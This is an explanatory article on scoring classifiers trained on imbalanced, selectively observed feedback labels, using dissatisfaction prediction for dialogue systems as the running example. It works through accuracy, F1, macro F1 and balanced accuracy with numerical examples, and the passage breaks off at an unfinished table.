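# Evaluating classifiers on biased feedback labels: accuracy, F1 and their alternatives under class imbalance

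## Classifiers, feedback labels and the scores used to test them

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. To test it, a developer runs it on a test set of cases whose correct classes are already on record and compares its predictions with those recorded classes, called labels. A score such as accuracy or F1 summarizes the comparison in one number. In some test sets, the labels come from independent annotators who read and judge each case. Many others use feedback labels, which record what a user or decision-maker did, such as a rating, a click, an accepted code suggestion or a repaid loan. Feedback labels are plentiful and easy to collect, but most of them usually fall in one class, and they exist only for cases that somebody showed to a user or approved.

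A classifier that predicts whether the user of a chatbot or voice assistant will be dissatisfied with a reply can help an operator find failures among the many replies that nobody rated. Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, built one for Amazon's assistant Alexa. They explained that hired annotators could not supply all its labels because annotators have to guess at the user's goal and because Alexa offered tens of thousands of third-party functions, far too many to annotate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, point out that a short recommendation may please one user and disappoint another who expected detailed steps, so they took their labels for 6,474 replies from the 90 people who had held the conversations.

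Researchers have to decide how to turn such feedback into two classes. Wang and colleagues' users rated replies from 1 to 5, and a 3 counts as dissatisfied; a lower cutoff would have made the dissatisfied class smaller. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) classified 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations. They put a message in the dissatisfied class if it came straight after a reply that the user had reported as dissatisfying, and every other message in the opposite class, which made 17.8 percent of the messages dissatisfied.

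### One confusion matrix

Suppose the classifier has processed 1,000 replies, 100 of which left the user dissatisfied. It flags 170 replies, of which 80 left the user dissatisfied and 90 did not. With "dissatisfied" as the positive class, these are 80 true positives (TP) and 90 false positives (FP). The 20 dissatisfying replies it missed are false negatives (FN), and the remaining 810 replies are true negatives (TN). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

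| | Predicted dissatisfied | Predicted satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Satisfied | 90 (FP) | 810 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The story about replies is invented, but its four counts match the worked example in the tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). The accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy below also match the tutorial's.

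| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 890/1,000 = 0.890 |
| Precision, dissatisfied | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/170 = 0.471 |
| Recall, dissatisfied | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 0.800 |
| F1, dissatisfied | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160/270 = 0.593 |
| F1, satisfied | same formula, "satisfied" as positive class | 1,620/1,730 = 0.936 |
| Macro F1 | plain mean of the class F1 scores | 0.765 |
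| Weighted F1 | mean of the class F1 scores, weighted by class size | 0.902 |
| Micro F1 | 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), summed over classes | 1,780/2,000 = 0.890 |
| Balanced accuracy | plain mean of the class recalls | (0.800 + 0.900)/2 = 0.850 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one satisfied user in ten, but precision is low because satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users nine to one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies nearer the lower of the two and drops when the positive class gets rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. The formula does not include TN, so the 810 satisfied users whom the classifier did not flag have no effect on the F1 for the dissatisfied class. Baygin and colleagues held TP at 90 and FP and FN at 10 each, raised TN from 0 to 10,000, and got an F1 of 0.900 every time.

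If the two classes swap roles, the 810 true negatives become true positives, the 20 misses become false positives and the 90 false alarms become false negatives, which raises F1 to 0.936. An F1 for a two-class problem is therefore hard to interpret unless the author names the positive class. Macro F1 weights the two classes equally, while weighted F1 gives the satisfied class nine tenths of the weight and here comes out above accuracy. Balanced accuracy uses only the recalls, so it can be high (0.850 here) even when more than half of the alarms are false.

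Real classifiers of dissatisfaction do much worse than this invented one. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the best F1 for dissatisfied replies was 0.3655. Most classifiers produce a score, and the confusion matrix depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "dissatisfied". Saito and colleagues therefore reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Their best method got about 33 percent, while a random ranking would get about 17.8 percent, the prevalence of dissatisfaction in their data.

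It is no coincidence that micro F1 and accuracy are both 0.890. Let every case have exactly one label and get exactly one prediction, and let c predictions be right and e wrong. A right prediction adds one true positive, for its own class. A wrong one adds a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class, which is the reason that *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives for the identity. The sums are then c, e and e, and

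micro F1 = 2c / (2c + e + e) = c / (c + e) = accuracy.

*Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (2021) reaches the same result with a proof that works only for two classes. The proof sets the summed true positives equal to the summed true negatives, but with three classes each correct prediction adds one true positive and two true negatives. The result still holds for any number of classes if the sums include all of them. Summing over the dissatisfied class alone gives that class's ordinary F1, 0.593.

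### How display shapes the labels

Each of the 1,000 labels exists because a system showed a reply and a user reacted to it, and labels can go wrong at either step.

Items the system did not show get no label. In research on recommender systems, which pick songs, films or products for a user, this is called exposure bias, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) traces it partly to the policy of the previous recommender, which controlled what users could see. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that a user may not have clicked on an item because they never saw it, not because they weren't interested. When the decision concerns a person, the usual term is selective labels. For example, a refused loan has no repayment record. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological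 prognosis, the treatment decision determines which patients have an observed recovery outcome.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how far selective labels can mislead. Each person has one feature x, equal to −1 for 90 percent of people and +1 for the rest. Everybody would have the good outcome (repaying a loan, say), and nobody's behaviour changes. The model estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the weight θ may lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum. On data from everybody, the best weight is 0. But a model with any positive weight accepts only people with x = +1. They all repay, so a developer who refits the model on their records will push the weight to its maximum. It follows that the refitted model, with a cut at one half, is right about every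 person it accepted but only about one person in ten overall.

Only some users respond to what they were shown, and whether they respond can depend on their opinion of it. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, in which 64.85 percent said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94 percent said they "very often" rate songs they love, and 37 percent said the same of songs they feel neutral about. Each listener then rated ten randomly chosen songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these than among the ratings the same listeners had entered on their own. Part of the gap arose because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, and so heard more of it. Changes of opinion do not explain it, because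 when a listener had rated the same song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed.

Alexa's feedback was also skewed towards satisfied users. After some replies it asked "Did I answer your question?", and in about 35 percent of the 7,447 cases that Park and colleagues examined, the user answered neither yes nor no. The largest group of these users said nothing, and most of them seemed to have had a satisfying experience. Users who interrupted Alexa never heard the question, and interruption is strongly linked to dissatisfaction. When users did answer yes or no, trained annotators agreed with them 97.4 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.7877. If users and annotators said "no" equally often, these figures imply that between 6 and 7 percent of the answers were "no" (a calculation that Park and colleagues do not make). They attribute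 the high agreement partly to the skew towards satisfied users.

A system's output can also change how people respond to it. People click more on items near the top of a list whatever their merit (position bias), and drift towards the opinions of others (conformity bias). Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect with paid annotators instead of users. Five annotators tagged each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York with themes, and a majority vote decided each label. The same GPT-4 tags had an average weighted F1 of 0.47 against labels from annotators who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had first seen the tags as suggestions. The number of quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 without suggestions to 19 with them.

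A prediction can change the outcome it is about, which is called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from those that make themselves wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a high-risk prediction for a disease that prompts early treatment and so helps to prevent the disease. Similarly, if an alarm from the dissatisfaction classifier triggers a better second answer and the user leaves satisfied, a correct warning is counted as a false positive in the confusion matrix.

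### Three kinds of missing label

When labels are missing, the reason matters a great deal. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme from Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, which *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) applies to test labels. Let x be the recorded features of a case, y its true label, and m = 1 if the label is missing.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if P(m = 1 | x, y) = P(m = 1), meaning that whether a label is missing depends on neither the features nor the label itself. Park and colleagues sampled feedback at 0.01 percent. If the users asked for feedback are chosen purely at random and all of them answer, the unlabelled replies differ from the labelled ones only by chance.

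Labels are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if P(m = 1 | x, y) = P(m = 1 | x). Whether a label is missing may depend on recorded features, but among cases with the same features it does not depend on the label itself. Alexa's question was available for only 43 types of request. The type of request is recorded, so a developer can see which kinds of reply are short of labels.

Labels are *missing not at random* when neither condition holds, typically because an unrecorded factor affected both the decision and the outcome. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working on small loans that human officers approved or refused, and notes that human decisions can draw on unrecorded "intangibles". An applicant who was refused after making a poor impression in person may have the same recorded details as one who got the loan, but be less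 likely to repay.

Dropping the unlabelled cases is harmless on average if the labels are missing completely at random. Otherwise, Dervovic and Cashmore warn, it will in general bias the estimate, and it is hard to tell which situation applies without knowing how the data came about. If labels are missing at random, a developer can in principle correct the score by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are short of labels, but this requires at least some labels of each kind. When a user interrupts Alexa, the interruption is recorded but the user never gets the question, so there are no answers from these users to weight. Neither method corrects a label that is present but that the display itself has altered, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

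### Unequal classes and selected labels

Class imbalance and biased feedback labels are separate problems with different remedies. Class imbalance can make accuracy misleading even if every label is correct and none is missing. On the 1,000 replies above, a rule that calls every reply satisfactory would have an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.890 for the classifier. The data in this example are sound, so a developer can address the problem by reporting a different score from the same confusion matrix.

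A different formula will not correct for selected labels, because the problem is in the data. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 15 of the 20 dissatisfied users whom the classifier missed say little. Their messages give the classifier no evidence of dissatisfaction, and the users leave without rating the reply, so they are missing from the test set. The remaining 985 cases are 80 true positives, 5 false negatives, 90 false positives and 810 true negatives.

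| Score | All 1,000 replies | The 985 with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| Recall, dissatisfied | 0.800 | 0.941 |
| F1, dissatisfied | 0.593 | 0.627 |
| Macro F1 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.921 |

The figures on the right are correct for the users who gave ratings but, except for precision, wrong for users in general. Precision for the dissatisfied class stays at 0.471 only because every reply the classifier flagged happens to keep its label. Balanced accuracy, a standard remedy for unequal classes, changes five times as much as accuracy, because one missed dissatisfied user lowers accuracy by 1/1000 but lowers recall by 1/100 and therefore balanced accuracy by 1/200. So a score that gives the minority class more weight also gives more weight to any selection bias in that class.

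Dervovic and Cashmore describe two bounds on a classifier's score when some labels are missing. The optimistic bound assumes that the classifier was right on every unlabelled case, and the pessimistic bound assumes that it was wrong on all of them. In the example, the 15 silent users account for 1.5 percent of the labels, and the bounds put recall between 0.800 and 0.941 and accuracy between 0.890 and 0.905. The true scores in this case equal the pessimistic bounds. Dervovic and Cashmore also computed the bounds with 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels missing and judged them too loose to be useful to practitioners. A developer who wants tighter bounds has to know or assume something about why the labels are missing.

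## Predicting which users of a dialogue system are dissatisfied

A task-oriented dialogue system helps users do something specific, such as book a hotel or a train. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that predict whether the user is satisfied with the system's latest reply. They used two collections of English dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, for which annotators in an earlier project had rated the user's satisfaction at each turn (one user message and the system's reply). These ratings are not feedback labels, because they didn't come from the users, but they are just as imbalanced, and the published scores are detailed enough to show how the imbalance affects each measure.

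The annotators rated turns from 1 to 5, and Abolghasemi and colleagues count a 1 or a 2 as dissatisfied. This gives 737 dissatisfied turns among the 12,553 in MultiWOZ. Another 11,141 turns got a 3, which Wang and colleagues also count as dissatisfied. With their cutoff, 95 percent of all turns would be dissatisfied and the satisfied ones would be the minority class.

### Always answering "satisfied"

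The MultiWOZ test set has 811 satisfied turns and 40 dissatisfied ones. One of the classifiers was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). The table compares its published scores, in percent, with those of a constant classifier, which always answers "satisfied".

| Score | Fine-tuned BERT | Always "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
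| Accuracy | 95.30 | 811/851 = 95.30 |
| Macro precision | 47.65 | (811/851 + 0)/2 = 47.65 |
| Macro recall | 50.00 | (811/811 + 0/40)/2 = 50.00 |
| Macro F1 | 48.80 | (1,622/1,662 + 0)/2 = 48.80 |

The constant classifier never predicts "dissatisfied", so its precision for that class is 0/0, which evaluation software usually sets to 0. All four of its scores match BERT's to the last digit, and BERT could only have got these scores by never predicting "dissatisfied" either. An accuracy of 811/851 means that BERT found exactly as many dissatisfied turns as it raised false alarms, and if it had found even one, its macro recall would be 51.2 or more. On SGD, BERT did slightly worse than a constant classifier, since the published scores imply that it wrongly labelled four turns as dissatisfied and found none that were.

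A reader who saw only the accuracy of 95.30 percent would have no reason to suspect any of this. To see what accuracy rewards here, start from the constant classifier, which is right on every satisfied turn and wrong on every dissatisfied one. Each dissatisfied turn that a real classifier finds adds one right answer, and each false alarm takes one away. Its accuracy therefore differs from the constant's by

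(TP − FP) / N,

where "dissatisfied" is the positive class and N is the number of turns. So a classifier beats the constant on accuracy only if more than half of its alarms are right. A support team might be glad to look at three conversations to find one unhappy user, but a classifier that good would lose to one that never raises an alarm.

### The F1 of a constant answer

F1 has the same weakness if the common class is the positive one. Let p be the prevalence of the positive class, and let a classifier call all N cases positive. Then TP = pN, FP = (1 − p)N and FN = 0, and

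F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p).

A classifier that always predicts the positive class has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of examples that are positive. If "satisfied" is the positive class, p is 811/851 and this F1 is 0.976. If "dissatisfied" is the positive class, p is 40/851 and the F1 is only 0.090. On a balanced test set it is 0.667, so an F1 of 0.65 is poor there but very good on a test set where the positive class is rare.

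Among rules that ignore the dialogue, calling every case positive gives the highest expected F1, about 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence of positive cases. If a classifier calls a random share q of N cases positive, it will produce on average pqN true positives, (1 − p)qN false positives and p(1 − q)N false negatives, which gives an F1 of about 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q, so it is highest when every case is called positive. The value 2p / (1 + p) is therefore the natural floor to compare with any published F1, and calculating it requires only the prevalence.

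Macro F1 (again the plain mean, though some authors use another formula) makes a constant classifier easier to spot than accuracy does. Such a classifier has an F1 of zero on the class it never predicts, so its macro F1 is p / (1 + p), where p is now the prevalence of the class it always predicts. This is always below 0.5. BERT's macro F1 of 48.80% is the score a constant classifier gets.

### Recovering the counts behind a published score

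Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested ASAP, a 2023 classifier that models how a user's satisfaction develops from turn to turn. They report 94.95 percent accuracy and 72.39 percent macro recall, but not the confusion matrix or the F1 for each class. Both can be calculated from the reported scores and the known class sizes.

Let a be the number of dissatisfied turns that ASAP found and b the number of false alarms. An accuracy of 94.95 percent on 851 turns means 808 right answers, so

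a + (811 − b) = 808, and b = a + 3.

Macro recall is balanced accuracy under another name:

(a/40 + (811 − b)/811) / 2 = 0.7239.

Putting b = a + 3 into the second equation gives a = 19.0, so b = 22. As a check, 19 true positives, 22 false positives, 21 false negatives and 789 true negatives give a macro precision of 71.87 percent and a macro F1 of 72.13 percent, which match the published values.

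The same arithmetic works for the other classifiers. Two of them, Zephyr and Mistral, are small open language models that had no training on the task, only a prompt with one satisfied and one dissatisfied dialogue as examples (few-shot prompting). "Up-sampled" means that the training data contained extra copies of the dissatisfied turns. The accuracy and macro F1 figures for the real classifiers are published. The counts, the F1 for the dissatisfied class and the two constant rows are calculated.

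| Classifier | Found, of 40 | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1, dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" (= BERT) | 0 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.488 | 0 |
| Always "dissatisfied" | 40 | 811 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| BERT, up-sampled ×10 | 7 | 19 | 0.939 | 0.590 | 0.212 |
| ASAP | 19 | 22 | 0.949 | 0.721 | 0.469 |
| ASAP, up-sampled ×20 | 19 | 56 | 0.910 | 0.641 | 0.330 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 198 | 0.738 | 0.482 | 0.119 |
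| Mistral | 12 | 141 | 0.801 | 0.506 | 0.124 |

ASAP is worth running for a team that wants to find unhappy users. Of the 41 turns it flags, 19 are dissatisfied, whereas 41 turns picked at random would contain about two. But ASAP gets three fewer turns right than the constant classifier, and its F1 for satisfied turns is also lower, at 0.973 against 0.976. A team that relied on either accuracy or that F1 would wrongly reject it.

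ASAP's macro F1 of 0.72 is well above the constant classifier's, but it is easy to read too much into it. Half of the average is the F1 for the satisfied class, which is about 0.97 for any classifier that rarely raises an alarm. Such a classifier has a macro F1 of roughly (0.97 + F1 for dissatisfied turns) / 2, which is always between about 0.49 and 0.99. The F1 of 0.47 for the dissatisfied class is closer to what the team cares about, since it combines a precision of 46 percent and a recall of 47.5 percent. But it counts a missed user and a wasted check as equally bad, and few teams would agree. The counts are more useful because they show that somebody reads 41 conversations, 19 of which contain an unhappy user, while 21 other unhappy users go unnoticed.

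Up-sampling did not help ASAP find more dissatisfied turns. With 20 copies of each, it again found 19 and raised 34 more false alarms.

The SGD test set has 848 satisfied and 76 dissatisfied turns. ASAP found 22 of the 76 (29 percent) with 19 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.38 for dissatisfied turns. It classified only three more turns correctly than the constant classifier (92.10 against 91.77 percent accuracy). Comparing accuracy with the constant classifier's therefore favors ASAP on SGD but not on MultiWOZ, although ASAP was better at finding dissatisfied turns on MultiWOZ.

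### How much 40 cases can show

A recall of 19 out of 40 is a rough estimate. If the 40 turns are a random sample of all the dissatisfied turns the system might produce, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 33 to 63 percent (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). At those limits the classifier would find 13 or 25 of the 40 turns, and if the false alarms stayed at 22, F1 for the dissatisfied class would be 0.35 or 0.57. If several turns come from the same dialogue, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

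Recall for satisfied turns is 789 out of 811, with a narrow interval of about 96 to 98 percent. Accuracy looks stable because it depends mostly on this class, but the team does not need to know how well the classifier recognizes satisfied turns.

The test set also has too few dissatisfied turns to show whether Zephyr or ASAP finds more unhappy users. Zephyr found 15 of 40, and its confidence interval of roughly 24 to 53 percent overlaps heavily with ASAP's. The 811 satisfied turns are enough to show that Zephyr raises far more false alarms, 198 against ASAP's 22.

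Estimating a recall near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 dissatisfied turns. At this test set's prevalence, finding that many would mean annotating about 8,200 turns. All of MultiWOZ, including the training portion, has 737 dissatisfied turns.

### A test set with more dissatisfied turns

For a cheaper source of dialogues, Abolghasemi and colleagues gave GPT-4 each test dialogue and asked it to rewrite only the system's last reply, so that a satisfied user would be dissatisfied, or the reverse. In one dialogue, the user asks whether a guesthouse has any restrictions on young children. The original reply says that children are welcome, and GPT-4's version says that the system isn't sure about the policy and offers to look for somewhere else. Two human annotators then judged each new dialogue, and a third broke ties. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.84).

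GPT-4 flipped 524 of the 811 satisfied turns to dissatisfied and 19 of the 40 dissatisfied turns to satisfied, and Abolghasemi and colleagues kept only those. The resulting counterfactual set is 96.5 percent dissatisfied, whereas the original is about 95 percent satisfied. They also tested a mixed set that combines the two.

| | Original | Counterfactual | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied / dissatisfied turns | 811 / 40 | 19 / 524 | 830 / 564 |
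| Accuracy, BERT | 95.30 | 3.50 | 59.54 |
| Accuracy, ASAP | 94.95 | 4.24 | 59.61 |
| Accuracy, Zephyr | 73.80 | 88.95 | 79.70 |
| Accuracy, Mistral | 80.14 | 82.32 | 80.99 |
| Dissatisfied turns found by ASAP | 19 of 40 | 14 of 524 | 33 of 564 |
| Dissatisfied turns found by Zephyr | 15 of 40 | 465 of 524 | 480 of 564 |

BERT scored 3.50 percent (19/543) because it kept answering "satisfied", a rule that had previously scored 95 percent. On the mixed set, Mistral had the highest macro F1 at 80.37 and Zephyr was next at 79.46, while ASAP got 42.21 and BERT 37.32. Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that few-shot language models are more robust than fine-tuned classifiers when a test set contains more dissatisfied users, and they attribute the difference to the abundance of satisfied turns in the fine-tuned models' training data.

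Prevalence fully explains BERT's results, because a constant answer is right exactly as often as its class occurs. It does not explain ASAP's. Recall for dissatisfied turns is calculated from those turns alone, so adding more of the same kind should leave it roughly unchanged. At 47.5 percent recall, ASAP would have found about 249 of the 524 new dissatisfied turns, and even at the bottom of its confidence interval it would have found more than 170, but it found 14. The new dissatisfied turns must therefore differ in content from the old ones. The language models' results are consistent with this, as Zephyr found 37.5 percent of the original dissatisfied turns and 89 percent of the new ones.

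To estimate the effect of changing prevalence alone, we can apply each classifier's recall for the two classes on the original set to the class sizes of the mixed set. ASAP would then be right on about 77 percent of turns, Mistral on 61 percent and Zephyr on 60 percent. ASAP has the highest recall for both classes on the original dialogues, so it would be the most accurate at any prevalence, though its lead on the dissatisfied class rests on 40 turns. The reversal in the published results comes from the replies that GPT-4 wrote. Abolghasemi and colleagues also raised the share of dissatisfied turns in steps of five percentage points, but they drew the extra turns from the counterfactual set, so each step changed the content as well.

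Even so, ASAP flagged only 24 of the 543 counterfactual dialogues, so it mostly gave the same verdict whether the last reply was helpful or useless, although people could tell the difference. ASAP plausibly relies on the conversation before the last reply, which works on ordinary dialogues but misses a sudden failure.

### Do replies written by GPT-4 favour the language models?

Zephyr and Mistral may have had an easier task than the phrase "dissatisfied users" implies. GPT-4's instructions described an unsatisfying reply as one in which the system fails to understand and fulfil the user's request, and the prompt for Zephyr and Mistral defined "dissatisfied" in nearly the same words. The two models were in effect checking whether a reply matched GPT-4's instructions for writing an unsatisfying one. BERT and ASAP had no such definition and had to learn the annotators' standard from examples.

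The selection of replies also matters, because the new set leaves out the 287 satisfied turns that GPT-4 failed to flip, which are presumably the borderline ones. The annotators also chose between two labels instead of rating from 1 to 5, so some replies that would once have got a 3, and counted as satisfied, may now count as dissatisfied.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that test items written by a language model are easier for language models in general. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests and kept only items that a person had judged valid. On DROP, the test about quantities, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 59.3 on the human-written items to 81.8 on the generated ones. Models from other companies also improved, with Llama 3.3 rising from 50.5 to 74.6 and Qwen 2.5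 from 57.9 to 75.8. The ranking of models could change too. On the other test, about negation, Llama ranked first of five models on the human-written questions and last on the generated ones, measured by how often a model answered every version of a question correctly.

A model may have a further advantage on items it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write test sets for translation from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English, and scored the translations with an independent metric. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test set than on the other two models' sets. This matters less for *CAUSE*, where GPT-4 wrote the replies but was not among the classifiers. The effect is also smaller than the general easiness that Gill and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models write poorly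 and repeat themselves.

The shared definition, and the fact that model-written text is generally easy to classify, are reason enough to doubt that the language models' 80 percent on the mixed set would hold in real conversations. On the original dialogues, more than nine in ten of their positive predictions were false. A fairer test would use dissatisfying replies written by people or collected from a system's logs over a longer period.

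### Studies with ratings from the users themselves

More recent work has moved towards labels from the people in the conversation, and some of it reports F1 for each class. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) uses 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. Ratings up to 3 count as low satisfaction, and the paper's counts give 1,204 low ratings out of 6,506, or 18.5 percent. The constant rows below are calculated from that share, assuming it is about the same in the test portion.

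| Classifier | F1, low | F1, high | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "low" | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Always "high" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, with Fu and colleagues' full method | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no training or examples | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

None of the six models that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned without reinforcement learning reaches an F1 of 0.31 on low ratings, which a classifier would get by predicting "low" for every message. None reaches 0.90 on high ratings, the score for always predicting "high". The models are still better than either constant classifier, because neither constant does well on both classes, but seeing this requires the F1 for each class. Weighted F1 is misleading here too, since always predicting "high" would score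 about 0.73, higher than two of the six models.

The "minority" in the paper's title is the group of users who gave high ratings to 60 percent or less of what they rated. In this group 63 percent of the ratings are low, so low is the majority class, and always predicting it would give an F1 of 0.77. Fu and colleagues trained separate models for this group and for the larger, more satisfied one. In validation, one version of the model for the larger group scored 0.96 on high ratings and 0.00 on low ones. It found no dissatisfied turns, and neither did BERT on MultiWOZ.

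In the full data of Wang and colleagues, 1,261 of 8,060 rated replies are labeled dissatisfied, so the floor, the F1 from always answering "dissatisfied", is about 0.27 if the replies they tested on have the same prevalence. Eight of the ten methods in their main comparison score below this, including both versions of BERT. Their own method, which gives a language model a summary of what the user liked and disliked before, scores highest at 0.37. On a subset of 20 users, replacing Qwen3-8B in this method with the stronger and much larger GPT-5.4 mini raised the score only from 0.405 to 0.416.

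The area under the precision–recall curve, which Saito and colleagues reported, also has a baseline equal to the prevalence of the dissatisfied class. To draw the curve, one ranks all messages by the classifier's dissatisfaction score, then flags the top message, the top two and so on, noting precision and recall each time. If the ranking is random, any group of flagged messages has on average the same share of dissatisfied users as the whole set, which here is 147 out of 824. Precision then stays near 0.178 at every recall, so the area is also about 0.178. Every classifier's curve ends at this precision, because the last step flags every message. This is the same as always answering "dissatisfied", which gives an F1 of 0.30.

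An area of 0.33 is therefore meaningful in their data, but it would mean less in data with a larger share of dissatisfied messages. Saito and colleagues also ran small tests in other languages. Their best results in Polish and Japanese were similar, at 37.5 and 35.9 percent. But 13.2 percent of the Polish messages were labelled dissatisfied, compared with 26.1 percent of the Japanese ones, so the Polish result is 2.8 times the random level and the Japanese result only 1.4 times. The Spanish result of 55.2 percent is based on only six dissatisfied messages.

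In English, the best methods scored too close together to rank. A small BERT model scored 33.1 percent from the user's latest message alone. Its standard deviation was 2.7 points over five random splits of the data, each with about 44 dissatisfied test messages. A method that flags messages that are unusual compared with their neighbours scored 20.0 percent on the latest message and 32.8 percent when it also had the one before. The earlier message matters when the latest is very short, as when a user who had asked for an Instagram bio wrote only "SHORTER".

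GPT-5.1 scored only about 26 percent with the prompt-based approach that had looked strong on GPT-4's replies. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because Saito and colleagues asked the model for a yes or a no and so had no finer ranking from which to draw a curve. All these scores also leave out the users who were perhaps the least happy. In 50 of the 157 English dialogues, the user stopped writing right after the reply they had reported as dissatisfying, and Saito and colleagues had to exclude these dialogues because there was no next message to classify.

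## Macro F1 in the shared tasks of language processing

A shared task is a competition in which many teams build a classifier for the same problem. The organisers publish labelled training cases, then release test cases without their labels and rank the teams' predictions. SemEval, a large annual event in language processing, consists of such competitions. The labels usually come from annotators rather than users, but they are often as imbalanced as feedback labels, so many organisers rank the teams by macro F1.

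*Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) describes a typical shared task, in which teams sorted messages from people seeking emotional support into nine categories, most of them levels of psychological defence. The largest category, mature ways of coping such as humour, covers 51.8 percent of the 2,336 messages, while the rarest covers 1.5 percent. The organisers ranked teams by macro F1 because a team can get a high accuracy by favouring the largest category. Always choosing that category would give an accuracy of about 0.52 but a macro F1 of about 0.09. Of the 21 teams, the one with the second-highest accuracy (0.676) came eighth on macro F1 (0.330).

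### What organisers expect of a "macro" score

Few organisers of shared tasks explain their choice of metric well. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, read the overview papers of 42 SemEval classification tasks from the preceding five years and found that macro F1 was the most common score. Only 23.8 percent of the papers gave a formula for their score. When it came to justifying the choice, 73.8 percent gave no reason or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard", 14.3 percent gave a weak reason, and 10.9 percent gave a sensible one.

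The weak reasons were mostly that the labels are imbalanced or that all classes should have equal weight. Opitz objects that these reasons don't explain what problem the imbalance causes or how the chosen score fixes it. "Equal weight" can mean that the score is a plain average over classes, as macro F1 is. It can also mean that the score stays the same when one class becomes more common, as long as the classifier handles cases of each class the same way. Macro F1 doesn't meet this stricter condition, because precision depends on how common each class is.

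The names of the scores also cause confusion. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, examined the results of 3,867 papers in the database Papers with Code and found 63 different names for the F1 score. They also found that macro and micro averages may lack a standard definition. For 77.2 percent of the benchmark datasets, the database had only one kind of score, so readers who misinterpreted it had no other score to check it against.

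### Two formulas with one name

For macro F1 there are two definitions in use. Let P_i and R_i be the precision and recall of class i, and n the number of classes. The usual definition takes the F1 of each class and then the mean:

macro F1 = (1/n) Σ 2P_i R_i / (P_i + R_i).

The other takes the mean precision P̄ and the mean recall R̄ over all classes, and then the F1 of these two numbers:

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄).

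Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases belong to a rare class, and that a model flags a single case as rare, correctly. For the rare class, precision is 1 and recall is 1/50, so F1 is 2/51 = 0.039. For the common class, precision is 950/999 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.975. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.51, but the F1 of mean precision (0.975) and mean recall (0.51) is 0.67. The second figure is higher because it combines the perfect precision of the rare class with the perfect recall of the common class, although neither class has both.

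The table compares this model with four others on the same invented test set.

| Model | Flagged as rare | Of these, correct | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1 of averages | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
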